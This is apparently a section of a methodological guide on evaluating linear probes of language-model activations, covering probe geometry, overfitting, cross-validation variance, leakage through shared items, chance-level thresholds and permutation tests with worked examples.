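1. Each class average misses its true centre by random noise with variance 2/n in every dimension.
2. Half the difference between the averages is w = μ + ε, where the error ε has variance 1/n in every dimension. Its squared length is about D/n.
3. A new related text has the activation μ + z, where z is its own noise. Its average score is about |μ|², because a random ε is nearly perpendicular to μ.
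4. The noise z adds random variation to the score, with a standard deviation equal to the length of w, about √(|μ|² + D/n).

Leaving out the small error in b, the expected test accuracy is therefore

accuracy ≈ Φ( |μ|² / √(|μ|² + D/n) )

With |μ| = 1, D = 3,072 and n = 60, the term D/n is 51.2, and the accuracy is about 55 per cent. The probe's direction is then about 82 degrees away from μ, almost perpendicular to it. With 3,072 texts, D/n is 1, the angle is 45 degrees and the accuracy is 76 per cent. Stronger signals suffer less:

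| Distance of each class from the midpoint, \|μ\| | Best possible accuracy | 60 texts, 3,072 dimensions | 3,072 texts, 3,072 dimensions | 60 texts, 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 55% | 76% | 79% |
| 2 | 98% | 70% | 96% | 97% |
| 3 | over 99% | 88% | over 99% | over 99% |

Switching to an SVM would not help much here. *Theoretical Insights Into Multiclass Classification* (2020) explains that for two balanced Gaussian classes of this kind, no method can achieve a lower error than averaging does with the same data. Real activations are not Gaussian with equal noise everywhere, but *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models* (2021) found that mixtures of Gaussian classes approximate real classification tasks well.

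### Why real activations can do better

The most important assumption is that noise is equal in every dimension. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) measured the residual streams of six language models with roughly 5,000 dimensions each and found that 30 principal components accounted for 40 to 90 per cent of the variance.

If the noise has variance λᵢ along direction i, the same derivation replaces D/n with Σλᵢ²/n and multiplies the |μ|² under the square root by the noise variance along μ. Suppose that 30 directions have variance 1, the other 3,042 have almost none, and μ lies within the 30. Then Σλᵢ² is about 30, and a probe trained on 60 texts with |μ| = 1 reaches 79 per cent accuracy instead of 55. The extra dimensions barely reduce accuracy because they contain little noise for the probe to fit.

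In *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024) derived a more general formula of this kind and tested it on ResNet-50. They trained class-average classifiers to distinguish two kinds of object using one, two or five pictures of each. The measured error rates matched the formula well across many pairs of objects, and SVMs did no better than class averages. Classification from these few examples was accurate with activations from a trained network, but not with those from a randomly initialised one.

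Their formula is consistent with the table above, even though it favours variation spread over many dimensions. In the table, every added dimension brings its own noise, so the total noise grows. Li and colleagues instead compare classes whose total spread is the same relative to the distance between them. Spreading a fixed amount of noise over more directions leaves less in each one, including the direction that separates the classes.

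Concentrated variance can also make a probe less accurate. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) found that very few components explained 90 to 95 per cent of the variance in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia. These layers also had a few dimensions with huge values. Activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B reached about 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. If such a dimension varies a lot for reasons unrelated to the label, its squared variance dominates Σλᵢ², and the difference of means becomes useless. Rescaling the dimensions, or using a method that accounts for their variances, can reduce this problem.

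Keeping only the top components may discard the property of interest. In the final layer of the small GPT-2 model, one or two directions hold most of the variance. When *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) kept only the top 32 components there, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 29 to 269. The model evidently uses hundreds of directions in which its activations vary little.

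Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representation Size*, tested how many components to keep when predicting sentence sentiment from Pythia's activations. With 2,000 labelled sentences, keeping fewer components helped, especially in versions of the model trained for longer. With only about 100, keeping many worked better, which they attribute to a weak match between the sentiment signal and the main directions of variation. According to their theory, a regression without a penalty also does badly when the number of components is close to the number of labelled texts. The regression can then only just fit every label, so small accidents in the data produce large errors in the weights. A researcher with 60 texts therefore has no safe default and has to choose the number of components using only the training folds.

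### Overfitting lowers honest test accuracy

A probe with 3,072 weights trained on 60 texts certainly overfits, but overfitting lowers test accuracy, so it is not a reason to dismiss a test score of 80 per cent. In the Gaussian example, overfitting reduced test accuracy from a possible 84 per cent to 55. A probe that has fitted only chance patterns will average 50 per cent on new texts, provided that the test is sound.

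A misleadingly high figure must have another cause, such as leakage, reporting only the best of many layers, or luck on a small test set. Overfitting can make the effect of leakage worse, since a probe that memorises easily can also exploit leaked texts easily. Stronger regularisation may raise the score on a clean split, but it does not remove leakage.

For the same reason, a low score from few examples is weak evidence that the information is absent. With |μ| = 1, an ideal readout would classify 84 per cent of texts correctly, but a probe trained on 60 texts would, on average, get only about 33 of 60 new texts right, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. In *Before the Choice* (2026), a control probe's score rose from 0.394 to 0.752 as its training set grew from about 218 to 852 examples, although the model stayed the same.

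### What a linear probe misses

Some properties are out of reach for a linear probe however many texts it has. The standard example is exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. Write a = 1 if the first condition holds and a = −1 if it doesn't, and define b in the same way for the second condition. Suppose the activation consists of just these two numbers. A linear probe with weights w₁ and w₂ and bias c would need a positive score when a and b differ:

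w₁ − w₂ + c > 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + c > 0

Adding these gives c > 0. It would also need a negative score when a and b are equal:

w₁ + w₂ + c < 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + c < 0

Adding these gives c < 0, so no such probe exists. These are the labellings of the square that no line can separate. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) embedded a and b in 64 dimensions and trained probes to tell whether they were equal. Linear probes scored 50 per cent, while quadratic probes, which can also use products of two activation entries, scored 100 per cent. Quadratic probes can solve the task because the product a·b is 1 when a and b are equal and −1 when they differ.

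Bogdan's balanced analogies have this form. In the seed and chicken example, let a be +1 if the first half names the younger thing first and −1 otherwise, and define b the same way for the second half. The analogy is valid if a and b are equal, so a linear probe depends on the network to combine the two halves. If the network adds a·b to the activation as a third coordinate, the probe can read the answer from that coordinate's sign. If the probe fails, the network may still represent the order within each half without having compared the two.

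The main argument for linear probes is that a quadratic probe could succeed by doing the comparison itself. Each block of a language model begins by applying linear maps to the residual stream, so the next block could directly pick up a property that a linear probe can read. More flexible probes are also better at memorising. Li and Subramani found that these probes gained more on randomly assigned labels than on real ones.

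Subject–verb agreement shows how much the probe itself can compute. A subject and verb agree if both are singular or both are plural, so checking agreement is again a test of equality. Lee and Kondor trained 30 linear probes for simple properties, applied them to the activations of a subject and a verb, and used the resulting 60 scores to predict whether the two words agreed. In Pythia-410M, a linear classifier on these scores reached an AUC of 0.755, and a classifier that could also multiply two weighted sums of the scores reached 0.955. But the subject and verb came from different sentences, which the network had processed separately, so the nonlinear classifier must have made the comparison. Its success shows that the network represents whether each word is singular or plural, but not that it represents agreement.

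The argument for nonlinear probes is that a linear probe may miss information that the network represents and uses. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proved that if only k features are active at a time, the number of dimensions needed to read them linearly grows roughly with k², but only in proportion to k for nonlinear methods. A network could therefore store its features in too few dimensions for a linear probe to read them.

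Lee and Kondor add that two networks with identical outputs can have final-layer activations that differ by a linear transformation and a shift, so the choice of probe should not depend on which of the two a researcher studies. They prove that the only families of probes of limited size that meet this requirement are polynomials up to a fixed degree. Linear probes are the simplest of these, but the proof gives no reason to prefer them to polynomials of higher degree. The proof covers only the final layer, and they acknowledge that the middle layers may follow different rules.

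Whether a property looks nonlinear can also depend on how the researcher labels it. Othello-GPT is a small network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Its creators labelled each square black, white or empty and could recover the board only with nonlinear probes. Neel Nanda later found that linear probes work if the labels are instead "mine", "theirs" and "empty", relative to the player to move. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) likewise reports 99 per cent accuracy for linear probes. The first linear probes failed because they were trained to predict a piece's colour, which is an exclusive-or of whose piece it is and whose turn it is. A nonlinear probe can compute that exclusive-or, but a linear probe can't.

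Nonlinear probes can overfit small datasets even more easily than linear ones. Cover showed that the counting theorem also applies to curved boundaries, as long as the score is a weighted sum of fixed functions of the activation. The number of adjustable coefficients then determines how many labellings of a given set of texts in general position the probe can fit. A full quadratic probe on 3,072 dimensions has about 4.7 million coefficients. Even after reduction to ten components it has 66, enough to fit any labelling of 60 texts in general position, whereas a linear probe on the same components has 11 and could fit almost none. Lee and Kondor found such overfitting on the agreement task even with only 60 scores as input. A full quadratic classifier reached a training AUC of at least 0.995, but its test AUC in Pythia-410M was 0.872, compared with 0.955 for the classifier restricted to a single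 product.

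## Simulations of cross-validation: folds, variance and leakage

Testing a probe on 60 texts gives only a rough idea of its accuracy, even if nothing has gone wrong. If one finished probe classifies n new texts, each correctly with probability p, the share it gets right has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With 60 texts and a true accuracy of 50 per cent, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 6.5 percentage points, so about 95 per cent of results fall within 13 points of the true accuracy. A probe that only guesses will score 60 per cent or more about 8 per cent of the time.

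This binomial formula describes a best case. In cross-validation, the probes train on overlapping sets of texts, and each text is used for both training and testing. Simulations can measure the effect of this overlap and reuse, because researchers can generate thousands of new artificial examples to find a probe's true accuracy.

### How large the errors are

Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, simulated cross-validation with brain imaging in mind, where a typical study has about 100 examples. Each dataset had two Gaussian classes, separated so that a linear SVM could reach 75 per cent accuracy. Varoquaux cross-validated the SVM on 30 to 1,000 examples, measured its accuracy on 10,000 new ones, and repeated the procedure 1,000 times. The cross-validation was either leave-one-out, in which every example is its own fold, or 50 random splits that each held out 20 per cent of the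 examples.

The table gives the range that contains about 90 per cent of the errors, in percentage points. The "apparent" columns show the range a researcher would calculate from the spread of scores across folds or splits.

| Examples | Binomial formula | Leave-one-out, actual | Leave-one-out, apparent | 50 splits, actual | 50 splits, apparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±13 | ±18.9 | ±13.8 | ±15.3 | ±3.4 |
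| 100 | ±7 | ±10.3 | ±7.4 | ±8.1 | ±2.0 |
| 300 | ±4 | ±5.9 | ±4.1 | ±4.1 | ±1.1 |
| 1,000 | ±2 | ±2.9 | ±2.2 | ±2.1 | ±0.6 |

The errors shrink roughly with the square root of the number of examples, so for 60 texts they would be about ±13 points with leave-one-out and ±11 with random splits. The apparent ranges are only 0.73 times as wide as they should be for leave-one-out, and 0.26 times for the 50 splits. Varoquaux got similar errors from an ideal classifier that was not trained on the data, so most of the error comes from which examples are in the sample, and a better classifier can't remove it.

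Varoquaux also used real brain scans of a person looking at faces and places, but swapped the two labels in every second scanning session, so that the scans should no longer predict them. Varoquaux then tried to predict the labels with almost 50 analysis pipelines that differed only in standard choices, such as whether to use an SVM or logistic regression and how many points in the brain to include. The true accuracy was 50 per cent. Measured accuracy ranged from 44 to 52 per cent with all 12 sessions, but reached 57 per cent with six sessions and 71 per cent with four. Scans from one session resemble each other, so they contain less information than the same number of independent examples.

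Texts built from the same words have the same problem, and a probing study involves just as many choices, including the layer, token, penalty and scaling. Varoquaux found that published accuracies in brain imaging tend to fall as samples get larger. Reporting the best of several analyses would produce this pattern, but larger samples are also more varied and so harder to classify.

### Why the folds are not independent

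With 60 texts in six folds, each probe trains on 50 texts, and any two probes share 40 of those texts. The ten texts that test one probe also help train the other five. If the sample contains an odd word pair, it tilts five of the six boundaries in a similar way. The six scores therefore don't vary as six independent experiments would.

Bengio and Grandvalet, in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, split the variance of the average into three parts. For n texts in folds of m texts each,

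variance = σ²/n + ω(m − 1)/n + γ(n − m)/n

Here σ² is the variance of a single text's error (1 if the probe is wrong, 0 if it is right), ω is the covariance between errors in the same fold, and γ is the covariance between errors in different folds. The binomial formula contains only σ²/n, but even a tiny γ matters because so many pairs of texts are in different folds. With 60 texts, ten per fold and 50 per cent accuracy, a correlation of just 0.02 between errors in different folds doubles the variance and raises the standard error from 6.5 to about 9 percentage points.

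Bengio and Grandvalet proved that no formula can estimate this variance from the run itself without bias for every kind of data. Let μ be the true error rate. On average, the square of an error equals σ² + μ², the product of two errors in the same fold equals ω + μ², and the product of two errors in different folds equals γ + μ². To reproduce the variance, a formula has to give these three averages the weights 1/n, (m − 1)/n and (n − m)/n. Because these weights add up to 1, the result also contains μ², which would cancel only if the weights added up to 0. Formulas that use the errors in other ways are also biased for some kinds of data.

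One run of cross-validation yields only one average, and nothing in the run shows how much that average would differ for another sample of texts. Repeating the cross-validation with new folds doesn't solve this, because all the errors still come from the same 60 texts.

### A rough correction

A biased estimate can still be useful if the bias is small. Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, proposed a correction for the average of J random splits. If S² is the sample variance of the J scores, the usual estimate for the variance of their average is S²/J. They replace it with

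(1/J + test size / training size) · S²

The added term accounts for the correlation between scores from different splits. If that correlation is ρ, the exact term is ρ/(1 − ρ). Because ρ is unknown, Nadeau and Bengio set it to the test set's share of the data. This value would be correct if the error on a text depended only on the text itself and the number of training texts.

Suppose six folds of ten texts give accuracies of 80, 70, 90, 60, 80 and 70 per cent:

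1. The average is 75 and the sample variance S² is 110.
2. The usual standard error is √(110/6), or 4.3 points.
3. The correction replaces 1/6 with 1/6 + 10/50 = 0.367, so the standard error becomes √(0.367 × 110), or 6.4 points.
4. With six scores, the 95 per cent interval extends 2.57 standard errors either way. It runs from 59 to 91 per cent, whereas the usual formula gives 64 to 86.

Varoquaux's simulations agree closely with the correction. For leave-one-out, the correction implies that the usual error bars are about 0.71 times as large as they should be, and Varoquaux measured 0.73. For 50 splits with 20 per cent of the data held out, it implies 0.27, and he measured 0.26.

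When Nadeau and Bengio drew small samples from a large letter-recognition dataset, the uncorrected test produced far too many false positives. The corrected test's false positive rate was about right or slightly low. But they derived the correction for random splits, whose test sets can overlap, and its use with K folds is a rule of thumb. *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests* (2026) studies a different statistic calculated across folds and finds that, in one case, the correction overstates the variance with few folds and understates it with many.

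### Choosing the number of folds

Cross-validation trains each probe on only part of the data, so with few folds it underestimates the accuracy of a probe trained on all the data. The Gaussian formula from the section on geometry gives the size of the underestimate. The table assumes 60 texts, 3,072 dimensions and class means at a distance of 2 from their midpoint. Under these assumptions, a probe trained on all 60 texts would reach 70 per cent accuracy.

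| Folds | Training texts per probe | Expected accuracy | Probes to train for 28 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 65% | 56 |
| 5 | 48 | 69% | 140 |
| 10 | 54 | 70% | 280 |
| 60 (leave-one-out) | 59 | 70% | 1,680 |

Using more than five folds gains at most about two points, which is small next to an uncertainty of ten or more. The extra folds take little compute for one linear probe, but the compute adds up if the analysis also tunes settings or repeats everything with shuffled labels.

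The number of folds also has little effect on the variance. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) divides the variance into sampling variance, from the choice of texts, and split noise, from assigning them to folds at random. It proves that, to a first approximation, the variance of K-fold cross-validation does not depend on K, and that under further conditions leave-one-out has the lowest variance. The approximation requires the joint effects of several texts on the result to be small. A weakly penalised probe with far more dimensions than texts may not meet this condition, and in Varoquaux's simulations leave-one-out had larger errors than the random splits.

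AUC is an exception, because a fold's AUC compares related pairs with unrelated pairs only within that fold. Six folds with five related and five unrelated pairs each allow 6 × 25 = 150 such comparisons, out of 900 in the whole dataset. More folds mean fewer comparisons and more split noise.

Repeating cross-validation with new random folds and averaging the results reduces split noise, but not sampling variance. Over 11 runs of three-fold cross-validation in a scikit-learn tutorial with 100 artificial data points, single folds scored from 59 to 84 per cent, while each run's average stayed between 67 and 72 per cent. That narrow spread understates how much accuracy would vary across new sets of 100 data points, for which the binomial formula gives a 95 per cent range 18 percentage points wide.

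Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, measured how much repeated splitting improves the precision of a performance estimate. For ridge regression on simulated data, 200 random splits gave an estimate as precise as a single split with a test set about five times larger. Each test set was a fifth of the data, so repetition made the estimate about as precise as if the whole dataset had been new test data. Repetition helped more for methods whose fit varies more between training sets. Even with only 5 to 100 labelled examples, going from five splits to 20 helped every method they tried. For a small probing dataset, a sensible default is therefore five to ten stratified folds, repeated several times, with an error bar that does not shrink merely with more repetitions.

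### The leave-one-out trap

Leave-one-out has a further problem with balanced classes. With 30 related and 30 unrelated pairs, a classifier that ignores the activations and always predicts the majority class of its training data should be right half the time. But when the held-out pair is related, the training data contain 29 related and 30 unrelated pairs, so the classifier predicts "unrelated". The reverse happens when the held-out pair is unrelated, so the classifier scores 0 per cent. Aimacode, a site that accompanies an AI textbook, publishes an exercise in which students explain this result for 100 examples of each class.

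The same problem can affect real probes. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, generated random features and random labels, for which the AUC should average 0.5. Logistic regression evaluated with leave-one-out cross-validation had an average AUC of 0.23. The AUC was 0 with a very strong regularization penalty and 0.48 with a very weak one.

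The penalty pushes the weights towards zero, so the score depends mostly on b, which follows the balance of the training classes. In the example, the predicted probability of being related is close to 29/59 for each held-out related pair and close to 30/59 for each unrelated one. This small difference places every related pair below every unrelated one, and AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A researcher who chooses the penalty by leave-one-out AUC will therefore tend to make it too weak.

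Austin and colleagues remove the bias by also dropping one random training example from the class opposite to the held-out example, which would leave 29 of each. Folds with equal numbers of both classes also work. When Austin and colleagues reanalysed four published medical classifiers with their correction, the AUC rose by only 0.005 to 0.021, so the bias does little harm where the signal is strong. It matters most for weak signals, and a probe score well below chance is a reason to check for it.

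### Leakage through shared items

Unlike the leave-one-out trap, which makes accuracy look too low, sharing items between the training and test data makes it look too high. With random folds, 84 per cent of the test texts in Bogdan's 60 word pairs would have their reversed version in the training data. Suppose the activations contain no information about relatedness, but the random parts of the activations for a pair's two orders have a correlation of 0.5. Assuming 3,072 dimensions with equal noise, a difference-of-means probe would correctly classify about 99 per cent of the texts whose reversed version is in the training data. It would guess on the other test texts, for a total accuracy of about 91 per cent.

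With noise in only 30 dimensions, the total would stay under 60 per cent. Leakage is much more dangerous in high dimensions because unrelated texts are nearly perpendicular there, so even a moderate resemblance between two versions of a pair stands out.

Shared items are harder to notice when sentences are generated from templates. In *In Machina N400*, Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025) looked for the layers of Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, whose activations distinguish sensible sentences from nonsensical ones. They generated 1,520 sentences, such as "The baker near the school bakes bread" and "The baker near the school bakes sunlight", from a list that gives each profession a verb, an expected object and an impossible one. The AUC was above chance in layers 18 to 30 and peaked at 0.723 in layer 22 of 32.

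They used five stratified folds and do not mention grouping similar sentences together. If the dataset has a second sentence in which the baker bakes sunlight, this time near the river, one of the two can be in the training data and the other in the test fold. A probe with thousands of weights could then learn to associate "sunlight" with "nonsensical" without learning any general signal of nonsense.

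Memorisation is unlikely in this study because the classifier received only one number per sentence, the mean of all the rescaled activation values in the layer. Training could set only the rule's direction, steepness and threshold, and only the direction affects the AUC. The repeated nouns still make the result look too certain. If "sunlight" happens to lower the mean, it does so in every sentence that contains it, and so in every fold. The five scores then agree closely even if the result would not hold for other nouns.

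The standard error across the folds was 0.014. The Nadeau-Bengio correction raises it to 0.021, which leaves the peak more than ten standard errors above chance. The correction accounts for the overlap between training sets, but not for nouns that appear in more than one fold. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou acknowledge the risk of lexical leakage between folds and recommend testing on a separate set of sentences.

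They also rescaled the activations using medians and ranges from all the sentences, including the test folds. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (2019) shows that this kind of step can bias the result substantially, although many researchers consider it harmless because it doesn't use the labels. The paper's main example is selecting high-variance features. The bias from simple rescaling is probably negligible with 1,520 sentences, but perhaps not with 60.

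### Grouped folds and nested cross-validation

Grouped folds prevent leakage through shared items:

1. List what the texts have in common, such as a word pair, a noun, a story or a profession.
2. Put texts that share an item in the same group. If text A shares a word with text B, and B shares another with C, all three belong together.
3. Assign whole groups to folds, keeping the classes as balanced as possible.
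4. Train and test as usual, and judge the uncertainty by the number of groups rather than the number of texts.

The last step means that the 120 word-pair texts count as at most 60 examples. For the Phi-2 sentences, each group would contain a profession, all its objects, and any other professions that share one of those objects.

Grouping pairs that share an object or a scene can put nearly all the data in one group. This could happen with Bogdan's 342 object-scene pairs, which use 114 objects and 114 scenes. The alternative is to group by object and then remove from each training set all pairs whose scene occurs in the test fold. If the scenes are spread at random over six folds, this removes about 90 of the 285 training pairs. The probe becomes less accurate, but it can no longer gain accuracy by learning a scene's usual rating.

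Nested cross-validation protects against a different leak, in which the test labels influence the choice of settings. With 60 texts and ten candidate values of the penalty strength α, it could go like this:

1. Set aside an outer fold of ten texts.
2. Divide the other 50 into five inner folds. For each α, train on 40 texts and test on the remaining ten, five times over.
3. Take the α with the best average and train a new probe with it on all 50 texts.
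4. Test this probe once on the outer fold.
5. Repeat the procedure for the other five outer folds and average the six accuracies.

This takes 306 probes per layer. Choosing among 28 layers as well adds the layer as another setting in step 2 and raises the total to 8,406 probes. The chosen settings may differ between outer folds, which is not an error because the result describes the whole procedure, including the choice. Eve and colleagues make the same point and require only that everything the choice depends on comes from the training data. The inner folds also have to keep each group together, or the procedure will favour settings that help the probe memorise.

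### Does accuracy really zigzag between layers?

Noise in cross-validation can also look like a pattern across layers. Bogdan noticed that in the second half of Llama-3.3-70B, the accuracy of probes on the attention outputs jumps up and down from one layer to the next. To measure this, Bogdan correlated each layer-to-layer change in accuracy with the next change and found an average correlation of −0.33 over seven experiments. Bogdan suggests that adjacent layers coordinate what information they add.

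Pure noise that is independent across layers would give an even more negative figure. Suppose the true accuracy is the same in every layer and each measured accuracy has an independent error with variance σ². If layer 50 comes out too high by chance, the step up to it is too large, and so is the step down from it. Each difference between adjacent layers has variance 2σ², and neighbouring differences have covariance −σ², so their correlation is −0.5. Bogdan used rank correlation, for which normally distributed noise gives about −0.48. The errors of adjacent layers are probably not independent, since all layers process the same texts. If their correlation is about a third, noise alone produces −0.33.

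The correlations over longer distances also look like noise. If layers regularly alternated between strong and weak, differences two layers apart would have a clearly positive correlation. Bogdan found correlations between −0.08 and 0.09 for differences two, three and four layers apart.

Agreement between experiments is better evidence. In the large model, the ups and downs occurred at similar layers in different experiments, with an average correlation of 0.31. In the small model, the zigzag was stronger, at −0.41, but the average correlation between experiments was only 0.06, which is what noise would produce. Seven experiments give 21 pairs, each compared over about 40 layers. If the noise were independent between experiments, the average correlation across those pairs would almost always fall within 0.1 of zero.

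However, the experiments aren't fully independent. Three of the seven reuse items from earlier experiments, with the texts hidden under filler, so a quirk of those items could affect both versions. If each of the three shares items with just one other experiment, this affects three comparisons, and even perfect agreement in those would add only 0.14 to the average. Shared items therefore probably don't explain the whole 0.31. Dropping these comparisons could settle the matter, as could splitting each experiment's items in half and checking whether the zigzag is the same in both halves.

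Even real agreement between experiments would not show that layers coordinate, because some attention blocks may add vectors that a probe can classify more easily, whatever the property. Accuracy would then rise and fall at the same layers in every experiment, even if no layer's contribution depended on its neighbour's.

### Numerical differences between runs

The same text doesn't always produce exactly the same activation. Computers round the result of each addition, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions, and that order can change with the number of texts the model processes at once (the batch size). *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) tested how this affects probes in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using several batch sizes and number formats.

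When the probes read the last token of the input, changing these settings moved a probe's accuracy by at most 0.47 points and changed only 0.076 per cent of predictions. For 60 texts, that is about one changed prediction every 22 runs, which is negligible compared with the sampling error. When the probes read the 20th token the model generated, 2.8 per cent of predictions changed, mostly because rounding had led the model to write different words. With 32-bit numbers, varying only the batch size changed no predictions.

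Khatri trained each probe once, on thousands of texts, and then varied the activations it was tested on. Retraining on 60 texts could be less stable, because a probe with a weak penalty can put large weights on directions in which the activations barely vary, where rounding has more effect. Using one stored set of 32-bit activations for every analysis avoids the problem.

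## Data without signal: what accuracy chance produces

A probe that guesses between two balanced classes can score well above 50 per cent by luck. Researchers therefore need to compare a probe's accuracy with the whole range of accuracies that the same analysis produces on data without signal.

Combrisson and Jerbi (2015), in *Exceeding chance level by chance*, measured this range with brain recordings in mind. They generated 100 sets of Gaussian noise, divided the examples into classes at random, and varied the number of examples from 24 to 500. They ran ten-fold cross-validation with SVMs, naive Bayes (which treats the features as independent) and linear discriminant analysis (which fits a flat boundary between two Gaussian classes). With small samples, some accuracies reached 70 per cent for two classes and 50 per cent for four, where guessing averages 25 per cent. The spread was similar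 for all three methods. It changed little with five folds or with up to 20 repeats of the cross-validation, but leave-one-out made it wider.

These analyses were done correctly. If you guess the labels of 24 examples by tossing a coin, you will get at least 17 right about 3 per cent of the time, so a classifier should score above 70 per cent on about three in 100 noise datasets of that size. Combrisson and Jerbi saw the same effect in real brain recordings made before a stimulus appeared, when the activity could not yet contain information about it.

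### The threshold for 60 texts

If a probe guesses on n texts with two balanced classes, and its errors are independent, the binomial formula gives the probability that it gets at least z right:

P(z or more correct) = Σ(i=z..n) C(n, i) / 2^n

With two equally likely classes, random guessing has a 7.8 per cent chance of getting at least 36 of 60 texts right and a 4.6 per cent chance of getting at least 37 right. A single probe therefore needs 37 correct answers, or 62 per cent, for a p-value below 0.05. The lookup table in Combrisson and Jerbi lists 60 per cent for this case, but that is only 36 correct answers, so a probe has to exceed the listed value.

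Here n must be the number of independent items. Counting all 120 of Bogdan's word-pair texts would wrongly lower the threshold to 58 per cent. Under cross-validation the errors are not independent, so the formula can also understate or overstate significance. *The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging* describes a design with 15 test blocks in which a binomial test found nothing significant in 1,000 signal-free datasets, although up to 5 per cent should have been false positives. When each block was tested ten times and every test was included in n, the formula greatly overstated significance.

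### Reporting the best of 84 probes

Bogdan probed three activation streams in each of the 28 layers of Llama-3.2-3B: the residual stream, the output of the attention block and the output of the feed-forward block. That makes 84 probes for one property. If they guessed independently, the best would get about 66 per cent right on average. The table shows how the threshold for 60 texts rises with the number of probes.

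| Probes tried | Probability that at least one gets 37 right | Correct answers the best probe needs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 37 | 62% |
| 28 | 73% | 42 | 70% |
| 84 | 98% | 43 | 72% |

Real layers process the same texts, so their probes tend to make the same errors. If all 84 probes gave identical predictions, the search would be a single test and 37 correct answers would be enough. The right threshold is between 37 and 43, but we can't calculate it with the binomial formula.

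Choosing a classifier's settings by their cross-validated accuracy inflates that accuracy, just as choosing a layer does. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, generated signal-free datasets with 40 examples and 6,000 features, tried many settings on each, and kept the one with the best cross-validated accuracy. This accuracy averaged 58 per cent for SVMs and 62 per cent for shrunken centroids, a variant of the class-average classifier, but both were right only half the time on new data.

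Nested cross-validation removed the inflation. It gave 46 per cent accuracy for shrunken centroids. The leave-one-out trap described in the previous section is a more likely cause of this below-chance result than the one Varma and Simon give, since the outer loop held out one example at a time from two equal classes. They attribute the result to training on 39 examples instead of 40, but one fewer example can't lower the accuracy when there is no signal to learn.

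### The permutation test

A permutation test finds the threshold from the data themselves. For a search over layers and streams, it works like this:

1. Run the full analysis with the real labels and note the best accuracy over all 84 probes.
2. Shuffle the labels in a way that respects pairs and groups, and use the same shuffled labels for every layer and stream.
3. Repeat every step that uses labels, including stratifying the folds, choosing the penalty, and training and testing the probes.
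4. Note the best accuracy over all 84 probes, even if it now comes from a different layer.
5. Do steps 2 to 4 m times, for instance 999, and count the number b of shuffles whose best accuracy is at least as high as the real one.
6. Calculate p = (b + 1)/(m + 1).

If 14 of 999 shuffles match or beat the real result, p is 15/1,000, or 0.015.

The formula adds 1 because, without signal, the real result is one more draw from the same distribution as the shuffled ones. It is equally likely to take any rank among the m + 1 results, so it comes first with probability 1/(m + 1). *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that the more obvious formula, b/m, produces too many false positives. With 20 shuffles and a cutoff of 0.05, 9.5 per cent of signal-free results would count as significant. The b/m formula can also give a p-value of exactly zero, which stays significant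 no matter how many tests a researcher corrects for.

Repeating an analysis on shuffled labels can make the evidence look stronger than it is if the repetition leaves out a step. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) studied a direction in activation space that orders 75 social roles on five levels from micro to macro. Shuffling the labels while keeping the direction fixed gave strong evidence for the order. The evidence was weaker when the direction was also rebuilt from the new labels after each of the 20,000 shuffles.

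### Shuffling pairs and groups

The right way to shuffle depends on how the dataset was built.

| Dataset | How to shuffle |
|---|---|
| Word pairs, each written in both orders | Shuffle the labels among the pairs, and give both orders the same new label |
| One true and one false sentence per fact | Toss a coin for each fact to decide whether its two labels trade places |
| Many labelled positions in one text | Shuffle the labels within each text |
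| Objects that have or lack a feature | Shuffle the labels among the objects, so that the number with the feature stays the same |

Keeping groups together when shuffling labels also lets the test detect leakage. In the earlier example, a probe scores 91 per cent on signal-free word pairs because it recognises the reversed versions of its training texts. If both orders of a pair get the same shuffled label, the probe can still use this overlap, so the shuffled accuracy will also be about 91 per cent and the test will correctly show no evidence of signal. If each text gets its own random label, the overlap no longer helps, the shuffled accuracy drops to 50 per cent, and the leak looks like signal.

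To reveal leakage, the shuffled labels have to be used for testing as well as training. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) shuffled only the training labels when checking whether activations represent the probabilities of hidden states in a random process. This can show that the probe needs the correct labels to succeed, but it would not reveal leakage, because the shuffled labels a probe memorises no longer match the labels of the related test examples.

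### Why the maximum suits correlated layers

The usual alternative is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the cutoff by the number of tests. For 84 tests, each p-value would have to be below 0.05/84, or about 0.0006. The correction remains valid if the tests are correlated, but according to *Multiple comparison correction methods for whole-body magnetic resonance imaging*, it becomes so strict that it tends to miss real signals.

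Recording the maximum avoids this problem. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* explains, for brain scans, that a set of tests contains at least one false positive exactly when its highest score crosses the threshold, so controlling how often the highest score crosses it controls the chance of any false positive. Using the same shuffled labels in every layer preserves the correlations between layers. When neighbouring layers make the same errors, they score well by chance on the same shuffles, so the maximum rises less than it would if the layers were independent.

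If the 84 probes vary only as much as ten independent ones would, the best probe needs 41 correct answers out of 60 to be significant in a test of the maximum, but the Bonferroni correction still requires 43. A layer with a true accuracy of 70 per cent reaches 41 about two thirds of the time, and 43 less than half the time. The Bonferroni correction also requires at least 1,680 shuffles before any p-value can be low enough. A test of the maximum can give a p-value below 0.05 with 20 shuffles, though more shuffles make the estimate more precise.

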